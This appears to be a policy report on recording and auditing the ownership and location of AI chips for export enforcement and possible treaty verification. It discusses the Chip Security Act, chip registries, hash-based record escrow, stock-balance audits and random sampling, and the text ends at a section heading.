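The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from Bill Huizenga's office. Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported in July 2026 a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the defense bill. The House passed its version that month, according to *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), from Speaker Mike Johnson's office. The Senate still had to agree. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense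 Bill* (2026), which cited Politico.

According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills in the defense bill, so the Chip Security Act is likely to become law. As of December 4, however, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it, so the power to keep a record could still change. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from an earlier defense bill.

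The other two bills in the package would do little for record-keeping. As Faisal describes them, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. Congress would presumably receive details of those licenses, so a second copy would exist outside BIS. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips.

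Nvidia has started its own tracking program. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. The program could produce good records sooner than the bill would, and without a law. But Nvidia could change or end it at any time, and it would not cover the large cloud companies, which own far more chips.

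### Transfer notices and a US registry

In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a different duty, under which companies would notify BIS of exports, re-exports and transfers of ownership. Its purpose was also export enforcement, but BIS would have a history simply by keeping the notices, because each would describe an event at a particular time.

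In the earlier example, the Thai company had 10,500 chips left when export filings still showed 15,000. A notice of its sale of 4,000 chips to a neighbor would let BIS lower its count to 11,000 and know where those chips went. BIS would still count the 500 scrapped chips, because scrapping a chip is neither an export nor a transfer of ownership. The notices would also not cover chips that a company moved between two of its own buildings in the same country. Adding destruction and relocation to the list of events that companies must report would easily close both gaps.

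In 2026 Avellar and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a registry of chips' serial numbers and owners. Its main use would be export enforcement. It would help most with chips that turn up unexpectedly, since an auditor could look up a chip's serial number and see who was supposed to have it, without searching sellers' files. The record in the Chip Security Act, by contrast, could leave out the owner.

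A report on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, considers a US policy of registering AI chips. A registry that relied on export law for its information would miss chips that stay in the United States, as the Chip Security Act does. If owning a chip were enough to require registration, the registry could cover the chips that US cloud companies buy domestically and the TPUs that Google makes for itself. This would probably help an audit of the world's AI chips more than any improvement to the export records.

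A domestic chip registry would be harder to pass than a bill on exports. Export controls already give the Bureau of Industry and Security authority over chips that leave the country, and the Chip Security Act has support from both parties because it is aimed at smuggling to China. A registry would put duties on US companies that nobody suspects of smuggling, so its supporters would need another reason for it. Verifying a future agreement is one possible reason, but Congress has not yet accepted it for any chip bill.

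### Preparing for an agreement

Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, proposed in 2025 that allied states build a chip registry in phases. A shared registry could track chips after they leave a country, which a national one may not be able to do. If Taiwan and the main countries where distributors operate took part, the states could also compare what the factories made with what buyers received, using information that no single country has in full.

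Starting with allies would make the registry easier to set up, but it would leave out China, the country whose participation an agreement would probably need most. The registry would not cover chips that Chinese companies design, make and sell at home. China might also distrust records that its rivals had compiled without it. Still, the allies would have several years of records of their own chips to show China in negotiations. A phased approach would also let them find mistakes in the system while they still had few chips to register.

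In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Of the main proposals, it has the clearest connection to a treaty. As preparation, they call on governments to begin tracking AI chips before any treaty exists. Under the agreement, inspectors could use sales records to check states' declarations.

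These steps are recommendations, so a government would need a law or regulation to carry them out. A country might use an export law, as the United States could with the Chip Security Act. But a government preparing for a treaty would have to track its own companies' chips as carefully as its exports, because the other parties would want to check those too. The main practical difference between investigating smuggling and verifying a treaty is that smuggling investigators mostly need to know about diverted chips, while treaty inspectors also need to know about the millions of chips in lawful use.

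### Archives, current locations and alerts

Suppose a US company exports 1,000 chips to a firm in Singapore in 2028. In 2029 that firm sells them to a Malaysian company, which sells them to another Malaysian company in 2031. All the sales are legal. In 2032 the last company declares only 700 chips to inspectors.

If companies only had to report signs of diversion, BIS might have no record of any of this. If it recorded only the chips' current locations and users, it would know that the last company was supposed to have 1,000 chips, so inspectors could ask about the missing 300. But if the company replied that it had never received them, the inspectors could not tell from the record whether the chips had disappeared in 2029 or 2031. With a notice of each transfer, they could see how many chips each company had reported selling and buying. If the notices included serial numbers, they would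 also know which 300 chips to look for.

The table compares the proposals on this basis. The last column assumes that companies comply and that BIS or another record keeper preserves what it receives.

| Proposal | Who must act | Information | Recipient | Purpose | What an auditor could find years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act: optional record | Companies that make, sell, distribute or export the chips, if Commerce asks | Location and current end user of each chip | Commerce | Export enforcement | The latest location and user; earlier ones only if Commerce keeps old entries |
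| Chip Security Act: alerts | Companies that Commerce names in its rule; optional in the June 2026 text | Failed checks and evidence of tampering | BIS | Export enforcement | Suspicious cases only |
| CNAS | Companies that export, re-export or transfer chips | Each export, re-export and change of owner | BIS | Export enforcement | A history of transfers, but not of scrapped chips |
| Avellar and Grunewald | BIS, with information from companies | Serial numbers and owners | BIS | Mainly export enforcement | The registered owner of a particular chip; past owners if BIS keeps old entries |
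| EA Forum report | Companies that have to register chips | Registered AI chips | US government | Oversight of AI chips in the United States | Domestic holdings, if the duty covers all owners |
| Belfield | Allied states, in phases | Chips in the participating states | A shared registry | International governance of AI | Movements between members, if the registry keeps old entries |
| Scher and colleagues | Governments, before a treaty | AI chips under each government's control | The government that tracks them | A future agreement | Depends on how each government tracks its chips |

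A history of transfers is more useful than a list of current owners because anyone can work out the current owners from the history, but not the other way around. Keeping the history would also add little work, since a registry has to receive a notice of each transfer anyway to stay current and would only need to save the old entry when the new one arrives.

Commerce could therefore turn the record in the Chip Security Act into a useful archive of exported chips without another law. It would have to choose to start the record, ask for serial numbers and owners, and save every old entry with its date. The June 2026 text appears to allow all of this. Congress could make the archive permanent by changing "may" to "shall" and adding a retention period. A record of chips inside the United States, however, would require a new power to demand the information.

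## What a chip's record must contain and how it is kept accurate

Policymakers can use the information a treaty might demand as one guide to what each chip's record should contain. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each state 120 days to submit a register of its larger groups of AI chips and require an update at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' locations, types, quantities and network connections, and their serial numbers "where available". A state could probably meet the 120-day deadline only if its companies already had most of this information.

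The draft register has no fields for the owner or earlier holders. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a database that would include the ownership history and every transfer. The table combines the fields from the register and the database and adds what an auditor would need to check an entry.

| Field | What the company enters | Why an auditor needs it |
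|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | The maker's number for the individual chip | To tell it from other chips of the same model |
| Model and capacity | Exact model, rated speed and memory | To add up chips of different types |
| Board and server numbers | The serial number of each | To find the chip from papers that list only servers |
| Seller and buyer | Legal names and company registration numbers | To compare the entry with the other company's |
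| Beneficial owner | The person or company that ultimately controls the owner | To add up holdings spread over several subsidiaries |
| Holder | The company with physical control of the chip | To know who can give access to it |
| Site | Address and building | To choose where to inspect |
| Date | When the event happened and when the company entered it | To put events in order and notice late entries |
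| Supporting document | Its number and where the company keeps it | To check the entry against another source |

Companies should record each chip's speed and memory, not just a total in H100-equivalents, because a later agreement may define the unit differently. The draft treaty, for example, would leave groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and it applies this limit to memory as well as speed. Nvidia's H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes while staying well below the limit on speed. An auditor could not tell this from an entry of "10 H100-equivalents".

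A supporting document is most useful if a different company wrote it. Avellar suggests comparing invoices with carriers' tracking data, bills of lading and warehouse receiving reports. But Avellar warns that companies can forge documents, and expects such checks to work only against cheats of low to moderate skill.

### Owner, holder, site and user

Suppose a finance company in Dublin owns a server with eight AI chips and leases it to a cloud company from Singapore, which keeps it in rented space in a data center in Johor, Malaysia. The cloud company rents the server's computing power to an AI developer in Tokyo. The finance company owns the chips, the cloud company holds them, the data center's landlord controls the building, and the developer uses the chips.

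A treaty that counted chips by owner would add these eight to Ireland's total, while one that counted by location would add them to Malaysia's. If each state chose its own method, both countries might count the chips, or neither might. Inspectors would need the landlord to let them into the building and the cloud company to open the rack. If they suspected a prohibited training run, they would also have to question the developer.

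Each of these facts needs its own field because any one of them can change while the others stay the same. The finance company can sell the server, with its lease, to a bank without anyone touching the machine. The cloud company can move the server to another building, and the finance company may not hear of it for months.

A chip's use changes too often to belong in its record, since a cloud customer may rent the chip for only an hour. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate registry in which the data-center operator lists each job's size, model and project, and whether the job trains or runs the model. They do not consider a basic version of this registry strong evidence, because an operator could split one large training run into several jobs that look unrelated. Al Ramiah and colleagues would put the "declared end-use" in the chip's record, but this is only the buyer's stated plan. A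 company can buy a chip for weather forecasting and train a language model on it a week later. The chip's record could instead name the company that keeps the log of its use.

### One chip from factory to scrapyard

The next table shows the record of an imaginary chip, C-7710, which starts in the server from the lease example. Each event adds a line and leaves the earlier lines unchanged.

| Date | Event | Board and server | Owner | Holder | Site | Document |
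|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Manufacture | None | Chip designer | Packaging plant | Taiwan | Production log |
| May 2027 | Sale to server builder and installation | B-31, S-204 | Server builder | Server builder | Texas | Invoice and assembly scan |
| June 2027 | Sale and lease | B-31, S-204 | Finance company | Cloud company | Johor, first data center | Invoice and lease |
| February 2029 | Relocation | B-31, S-204 | Finance company | Cloud company | Johor, second data center | Transport order |
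| August 2029 | Removal for repair | None | Chip designer | Repair center | Singapore | Repair ticket |
| November 2029 | Sale to reseller and reinstallation | B-88, S-950 | Reseller | Reseller | Singapore | Invoice and assembly scan |
| January 2031 | Resale | B-88, S-950 | Hosting company | Hosting company | Jakarta | Invoice |
| April 2032 | Bankruptcy | B-88, S-950 | Hosting company, in liquidation | Liquidator | Jakarta | Court order |
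| May 2033 | Scrapping | None | None | None | Jakarta | Destruction certificate |

Both the seller and the buyer should record each sale. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025), like Shavit, would make the latest recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. This gives sellers a good reason to record sales promptly, but a dishonest seller might invent a buyer to avoid responsibility. Requiring an entry from the buyer makes that harder, though a seller and buyer could still collude.

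The link between the chip's number and the server's number is the easiest part of the record to lose. It can be lost as early as when the server builder installs a board that already carries eight chips. The builder's staff may scan only the board, and unless the board's maker recorded which chips are on it, no record connects C-7710 to server S-204. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be quick to set up, but the list leaves out the main server builders, such as Dell and Supermicro. In this example, the registry would show that Nvidia sold C-7710 to a builder but would have no record of the chip after that.

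Repairs can also break the link between a chip and its server. When C-7710 fails, a technician replaces the chip, but the server keeps its old number. If nobody logs the swap, the records will still list C-7710 in S-204 after a reseller has installed it somewhere else. An auditor who found it in Jakarta might suspect smuggling. Each replacement therefore needs two entries, one for the chip removed and one for the chip installed.

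Any one chip is rarely replaced, but replacements are common across a large installation. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, if failures are independent and newer chips are equally reliable, about one in six eight-chip servers and about 80 percent of 72-chip racks would have at least one replacement chip after five years. The simplest way to keep the record accurate is to have software read the chips' numbers from the running server after each repair and save the list.

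Relocation is easy to miss for a different reason, because a company that moves a server between its own buildings issues no invoice. Bankruptcy may not involve a sale at first either, but control of the chips passes to a liquidator who may know nothing about the records. The liquidator should have to take over the record-keeping duty along with the chips.

Scrapping needs the strictest evidence, because falsely claiming that chips were destroyed is an easy way to hide them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would count broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty's technical body had certified their destruction. No such body exists yet, so for now a company could ask the recycler for a certificate that lists each chip's number. An auditor couldn't tell which chips were destroyed from a receipt for "two tons of electronic waste".

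### Printed numbers and keys inside the chip

A printed serial number is practical in a warehouse because people can read it with the power off. But anyone can copy it, as with the relabeled dummy servers in the Supermicro case. A cheat can also move the number from one chip to another.

Newer AI chips have a second identity that is much harder to copy. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, explains that the H100's security system relies on secret keys fused into the chip at manufacture. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with a matching public key from the manufacturer. A dummy with a copied label cannot produce the signature, and a recording of an earlier answer fails because the random number is new.

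Avellar recommends using printed numbers for a first check and cryptographic ones for confirmation, which seems sensible because the cryptographic check takes longer and requires the chip to be running. For this to work years later, someone must record which printed number belongs to which key, and the manufacturer is best placed to do that. Inspectors also have to trust the manufacturer's list of public keys. Chinese inspectors might hesitate to rely on Nvidia's list, and US inspectors on Huawei's.

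Researchers have also suggested identifying chips by tiny, random differences that arise in manufacturing. Ansari notes that these "physical unclonable functions" still need research on their security and feasibility. But Ansari rates a chip registry as a near-term measure, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Ansari also argues that governance hardware only has to make tampering evident, not impossible.

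A correct signature shows that the real chip answered, but not where it is. A dishonest operator could show the inspector a dummy server that relays the question to the real chip in another country. Measuring how long the answer takes can expose this trick, because no signal travels faster than light. An answer that arrives within a thousandth of a second comes from at most 150 kilometers away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a research summary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining such checks with a central chip registry. The checks would help keep the site field correct after an unreported move. Avellar points out that they do not work for chips in transit or in storage. An operator with very fast private cables could also make a chip appear to be somewhere else.

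IAPS estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar estimates $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of servers that measure the delay. Even $12.5 million a year is small for an industry that sells tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips each quarter.

### How small a holding can go unrecorded

Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so requiring a record of each one would leave almost all electronics unaffected. The requirement would still be a nuisance for a university laboratory with four AI chips, so the usual proposal is to exempt owners below a threshold.

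Scher and colleagues set their limit at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that much. They calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the amount of training their treaty prohibits. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They call their numbers guesses and say the limit might have to drop to 8.

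This threshold is for inspectors, who can see how many chips are in a room. It would work badly for sales, because a seller does not know what else the buyer has. A company could buy 15 H100s from each of 20 sellers and own 300 without any sale reaching the limit. A better rule would require an entry for every AI chip when it is made and every time a dealer sells it. Only small owners would be excused from recording what happens afterwards. An auditor would then at least have the small owner's name and the date of purchase. A large company that later bought the chip would have to resume the record.

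Such a rule would still miss sales between small owners, as well as chips that small owners move or scrap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone could build a hidden cluster from "loose" chips. Under their draft, states should make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales but need not register every loose chip, partly because the researchers expect few to remain unaccounted for once states have listed the larger groups of chips.

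A fixed threshold also becomes less safe as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as an estimate cited by Scher and Thiergart suggests, a training run that takes two years on 16 H100s today would take about 27 days on the same chips in three years. A treaty could lower its limit in 2029, but owners who were exempt in 2026 would have no records from the years in between. Setting the threshold for records well below any likely threshold for inspections would be safer.

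### Tracing medicines by the package

Companies that handle prescription drugs in the United States already pass records of individual packages to one another. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress approved in 2013, requires manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and dispensers to exchange this data electronically. Each package has a barcode with a product code, serial number, lot number and expiration date, according to Freyr Solutions, a regulatory consultancy. When a wholesaler sells 500 boxes to a pharmacy, the pharmacy should receive data on each box, which it can compare with the delivery.

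The full electronic system has taken much longer than Congress planned. The requirements took effect on November 27, 2023, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave companies an extra year to build and test their systems, according to its *Drug Supply Chain Security Act Exemptions* (2024). FDA then granted more time because of problems with the electronic data, saying it wanted to avoid interrupting the supply of medicines. Pharmacies whose owners employ 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians had until November 2026. In August 2026, FDA extended their exemption to November 27, 2027, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *A Refill on Relief*.

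That is 14 years after Congress passed the law. On the same schedule, a chip law passed in 2027 would not apply to everyone until 2041. But larger drug companies had to comply sooner, and the smallest firms caused much of the remaining delay. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026), a trade publication, explains that small pharmacies have fewer resources to build or buy systems for exchanging and checking the data. The exemption also covers some of their trading partners, presumably because a wholesaler cannot exchange data with a pharmacy that has no system for it.

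Chips should be easier to track than medicines in some ways. A cost of a few dollars per item hardly matters for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, though it does for a box of tablets, and far fewer companies make and sell AI chips than medicines. But a box of medicine normally makes one trip to a pharmacy and stays in one piece, whereas C-7710 was in two servers, spent time in a repair center and passed through four countries after leaving Taiwan. Small resellers would probably be the weakest point, in roughly the same way that small pharmacies are for medicines. Avellar describes a few large chip distributors that supply a much more scattered network of these resellers. A common data format and free software for small firms would be worth having before any deadline takes effect.

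### Fixing a record in time without disclosing it

Sellers do not want competitors to see their customer lists and may resist sending them to a government. A company can instead deposit a hash of its records with an outside party. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but even a small change produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can work back from the hash to the file or find a second file that matches it.

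Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, developed a version for arms control, with North Korea as their main example. The United States wants a full list of North Korea's nuclear sites, while North Korea fears handing over a list of targets. Under their method, North Korea would commit to the full list at the start by publishing one hash, then reveal the sites one at a time as negotiations progressed.

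The same method works for chip sales. Suppose a distributor makes four sales in June 2027, including one of 400 chips to a cloud company in Jakarta. It adds a secret random number to each entry and hashes the result, which gives 3f1c, a870, 52de and e94b. (These hashes are invented; real ones often have 64 characters.) It then joins the first two hashes and hashes them to get 7c20, and does the same with the last two to get d15a. Finally, it combines 7c20 and d15a in the same way to get 9b06, which is the only hash it deposits.

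In 2032 an auditor asks about the Jakarta sale, whose hash was 52de. The distributor hands over that entry and its random number, along with the hashes e94b and 7c20. The auditor hashes the entry with its random number to get 52de, combines this with e94b to get d15a, and combines that with 7c20 to get 9b06, which matches the deposit. If the distributor had changed 400 chips to 300, the first and last hashes would both be different. The auditor learns nothing about the customers in the other three sales. Without the random numbers, someone who obtained a hash could try likely customers and quantities until one matched.

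The method also works for very long lists. To prove that one entry belongs to a list of a million, the distributor needs to share only about 20 other hashes.

A company could also cheat by leaving a sale off the list. Philippe and colleagues address omissions by dividing the map of North Korea into 151,200 points and including an entry for each, even if nothing is there. The United States could then ask about any point, and North Korea would have to reveal the entry it had committed to. Similarly, a chip seller could include an entry for every serial number a manufacturer had issued, marked "sold by us" or "never held". An auditor who found an undeclared chip could then ask each likely seller about the chip's serial number, and no seller could change its answer after the deposit.

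A company could also cheat by depositing different versions of its records with different parties and later producing the most convenient one. To prevent this, companies should make one deposit per period in a known place and include the previous deposit's hash in each new one, so that the deposits form a chain. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry 2025) describes such a chain for individual warheads. Every move, repair or inspection adds an entry to the warhead's "passport" with the date, place, operation, people responsible and previous entry's hash. The owner can reveal a single field, such as the location, and keep the rest hidden. Because the United States and Russia distrust each other's hash functions, the system uses one from each country, and a cheat would have to defeat both. A US-Chinese agreement could also use one hash function from each country.

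Companies could start keeping these records before there is a treaty. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed hashed inventories partly because most states were not yet willing to declare their warheads. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, considers protected declarations that a state could make without a treaty partner.

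If a company loses its file, nobody can reconstruct the records from the hash. Some companies should therefore also deposit a sealed copy, which is the full file in encrypted form. The key has to survive too, and the company could leave it with a second outside party so that neither party can read the file alone. A sealed copy would help most with small resellers, which are more likely to go bankrupt, while the hash might be enough for a large cloud company with good archives. The choice of outside party matters more for sealed copies than for hashes, because that party would hold the actual records.

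Neither kind of deposit shows that an entry was true when the company made it. If the distributor had sent the 400 chips to China and written "Jakarta" in its records the same evening, the hash would still match in 2032. An auditor could discover the lie only by comparing the entry with other companies' records or with the chips themselves. An early deposit makes that comparison more useful, because the distributor would have had to settle on its story in 2027, before it could know what the carrier's and supposed buyer's files would contain.

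## How auditors would check declared holdings against the records

Auditors would collect sellers' records, calculate how many AI chips a country or company should have, and compare the result with its baseline declaration. If the numbers differed, they would look for the reason. Finally, they would visit data centers to check that randomly chosen chips were there. Nobody has yet carried out such an audit, so the evidence comes from a draft treaty, arithmetic, and methods that researchers have proposed for enforcing export controls.

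### Collecting the sellers' records

The most detailed plan is in an appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Each government would order everyone in its country who has more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them. It would then use sales records from the previous few years to find owners who had not reported. The records would come from distributors, from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Huawei and Cerebras, and from server builders such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo.

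A government would have full access to its own companies' records, while foreign inspectors could spot-check limited samples. Scher and colleagues think the sales data would provide "some assurance" even against a secret state project, because a classified program has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for chips that an agency bought from an ordinary distributor before a treaty gave it a reason to hide the purchase, but less so for a government that can order chips directly from a factory it controls.

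The plan starts with the largest groups of chips. The table lists the plan's deadlines, the time each group would need for a training run that the treaty prohibits, and the researchers' ratings of sales records and similar supply-chain data.

| Size of group (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registering it | Time needed for a prohibited run | Value of sales records to the country's own authorities | Value to foreign inspectors |
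|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | Very useful | Very useful |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | Somewhat useful | Very useful |

Except for the very largest groups of chips, each deadline falls at about when the chips could finish a prohibited run, so the schedule is logical but extremely tight. By Day 10, the authorities should have found every group of more than 1,000 chips, relying heavily on sales records. They could hardly collect and match several years of invoices in that time unless sellers already kept them in a common format.

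The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not test results. They rated sales records of small groups as more useful to foreign inspectors than to a country's own police, even though the inspectors would see fewer of them. This may be because police can also find small owners through sting operations and offers to buy their chips, while foreign inspectors have fewer alternatives.

### The stock balance

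Once auditors have the records, they can calculate a stock balance:

Expected stock = chips received − chips re-exported − chips destroyed

Unexplained difference = expected stock − declared stock

For a country, "chips received" means its imports plus the chips its own factories supplied to domestic users. For a company, it means the chips it bought plus any it made for itself, and auditors count its sales to others instead of re-exports.

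Suppose a country's records show that it received 1,000,000 AI chips, and that its companies re-exported 20,000 and destroyed 30,000. It should have 950,000 left. If it declares 920,000, then 30,000 chips, about 3 percent of the expected stock, are unexplained.

Some owners may have scrapped chips without recording it, so the difference does not prove that anyone is hiding chips. Avellar cites a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year from a US research center. At that rate, about 4,500 of a million chips would fail each year, and three years of unrecorded failures would explain 13,500 of the missing chips. Timing can also create a difference. If the country receives 40,000 chips a month and its data centers take two weeks to unpack and register them, about 20,000 will be in the sellers' records but not yet in the declaration. An agreement should therefore set one cut-off date for everyone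 and require a separate list of chips in transit.

Double counting is another risk. If a distributor sells 5,000 chips to a reseller in the same country, and the reseller sells them to a cloud company, an auditor who adds up all the invoices will count 10,000. Serial-level records prevent this mistake because the auditor counts each serial number only once.

A matching total can be just as misleading. A government could leave 30,000 real chips out of its declaration and add 30,000 invented entries, and the totals would still match. Comparing serial numbers would reveal the trick, since the declaration would lack 30,000 numbers that appear in the sellers' files and contain 30,000 that no manufacturer had issued.

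A government could also hide the difference by claiming to have destroyed 60,000 chips instead of 30,000, which is why claims of destruction need such strict evidence. Re-exports are easier to check, because each chip that leaves one country should be recorded as received in another.

Smuggling is harder to detect. Suppose smugglers move 20,000 chips from one country to another. The first country's holdings will fall 20,000 short of its records, but the second country has no record of the chips arriving, so it can leave them out of its declaration and still match its records. Because the first country's shortfall is the only warning, auditors would need to check holdings against records for all the countries that chips pass through, including some with few data centers of their own.

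Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is roughly 3 percent of the world total. At the upper end of its very wide range, smuggled chips made up most of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In that case, China's stock balance could show no discrepancy while omitting more than half of its AI computing power.

### How accurate the count has to be

Suppose an agreement requires its members to cut their AI chips by 90 percent. If they have 100 chips and the auditors miss 5, the cut applies only to the other 95, which leaves 9.5. With the 5 uncounted chips, members still have 14.5 chips instead of 10. The real reduction is 85.5 percent, and about a third of the remaining chips are unmonitored.

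In the invented country, the same cut would reduce the declared 920,000 chips to 92,000. If the 30,000 unexplained chips were all in secret use, the country would have 122,000 chips rather than the 95,000 that a complete count would have left.

If a share *u* of the chips is uncounted and the agreement cuts the rest by a share *c*, the share that remains is *u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *c*). Uncounted chips therefore matter more as the cut gets deeper, and records that are good enough for a modest reduction could be nearly useless for a ban. With a 99 percent cut and 5 percent uncounted, for example, almost 6 chips in 100 remain instead of 1.

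For an agreement that limits training runs, the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 30,000 H100s could finish a run that their treaty prohibits in about nine hours. An agreement that allowed much larger runs could tolerate a larger error. The location of the missing chips also matters, and the stock balance doesn't show it. 30,000 single chips in university offices are much less dangerous than 30,000 in one building.

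### Tracing a difference through the documents

Auditors would probably first break the difference down by model, year and seller. If 24,000 of the 30,000 missing chips had passed through the same distributor, they would start by comparing its records with those of its customers. For example, the distributor's invoice might show 4,000 chips delivered to a cloud company in June, while the company's receiving log shows 3,200. Either one of the documents is wrong or 800 chips disappeared on the way. The carrier's record of how many crates it delivered could help auditors determine which.

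Avellar describes a similar check for export controls. An auditor picks a random sample of chips and follows each one through contracts, shipping manifests, bills of lading, transport logs and the receiving company's intake records. The auditor compares the parties, quantities and destinations with the export license, then with the carrier's and warehouse's papers. The idea comes from sustainable commodity certification, where auditors check every company in a supply chain. Language models could read much of the paperwork.

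Avellar compares ten verification methods and rates document checks as low in effectiveness, because companies can forge papers and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Tracking every chip would also be infeasible because there are so many small resellers in different countries. Once a foreign company owns the chips, US auditors may need a formal arrangement between the governments to see its files. A treaty could provide that arrangement, so document checks might work better under one than they do for export controls. They also disrupt data centers less than the alternatives, which makes them a sensible way to decide where to send inspectors.

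A seller and buyer who collude can make their copies of the records agree, so auditors also need a source that neither of them controls. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a C4ADS report on chip smuggling, combines Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. This shows that outsiders can find suspicious transactions without the companies' cooperation, although identifying a route is much easier than counting all the chips that took it.

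Auditors could also use electricity use as an independent check. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 30,000 of them need about 21 megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues consider power data very useful to foreign inspectors looking for groups of 10,000 chips or more, and suggest visiting aluminum smelters to make sure nobody has turned them into data centers. They do not expect power data to help with groups of 1,000 or fewer. Chips stored in a warehouse use no power, so auditors would also need interviews with technicians and hardware sellers, and protection for whistleblowers.

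### Choosing chips at random

Even when all the documents agree, some entries in a declaration may be false. For example, a chip may be in a different country from the one declared, or an owner may have listed a dummy chip. Since checking each of 920,000 chips would take too long, auditors would check a random sample.

If a share *f* of the entries is false and the auditors check *n* of them, the chance that they find at least one false entry is:

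1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the entries are false, about 299 checks give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false entry. Each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance that all 299 find nothing wrong is 0.99 to the 299th power, or just under 5 percent. For long lists, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the length, so it would be about the same for 920,000 chips as for 9 million.

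| Share of entries that are false | False entries in a list of 920,000 | Checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Checks for a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 92,000 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 percent | 9,200 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1 percent | 920 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01 percent | 92 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Sampling can therefore detect large-scale cheating with few checks, but it needs many more to detect small-scale cheating. If 299 checks find no false entry, the auditors can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the list is false. In this example, up to 9,200 entries could still be false. If the missing chips were working H100s, that many could complete a prohibited run under the draft treaty in about 30 hours.

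The formula assumes that auditors draw chips at random from the whole list and that the owner cannot correct an entry after learning which chips the auditors chose. An owner with a week's notice could fly a missing chip back. The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false entry. If a dummy chip fools the auditors half the time, they need 598 checks instead of 299. Finally, the formula assumes that the list is much longer than the sample. For a list of 1,000 chips, about 260 checks would be enough.

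Checking many chips in a few buildings would reduce travel, but it can invalidate the calculation. Suppose the 920,000 chips are in 200 buildings and all the false entries are for one of them. Inspectors who visit ten buildings at random have only a 5 percent chance of visiting that one, however many chips they check at each stop. They would do better to draw the sample of chips first and then visit the buildings where those chips are listed, or to use a remote method for the distant sites.

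A single false entry is also weak evidence of cheating, because a technician may have swapped a chip and forgotten to log it. An agreement would need a rule for how auditors respond to a false entry, such as checking a larger second sample from the same owner to see whether the mistake was isolated.

To find chips missing from the declaration, auditors have to draw a second sample, from the sellers' records, and ask the country to show them each chip. In the invented example, the declaration omits 30,000 of the 950,000 chips it should list. About 94 random checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Foreign inspectors could learn a lot from the limited samples that Scher and colleagues have in mind, as long as the inspectors choose the entries themselves from the complete file. If the seller had deposited a hash of the file years earlier, it could not remove entries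 beforehand without being detected.

### Inspecting the chips

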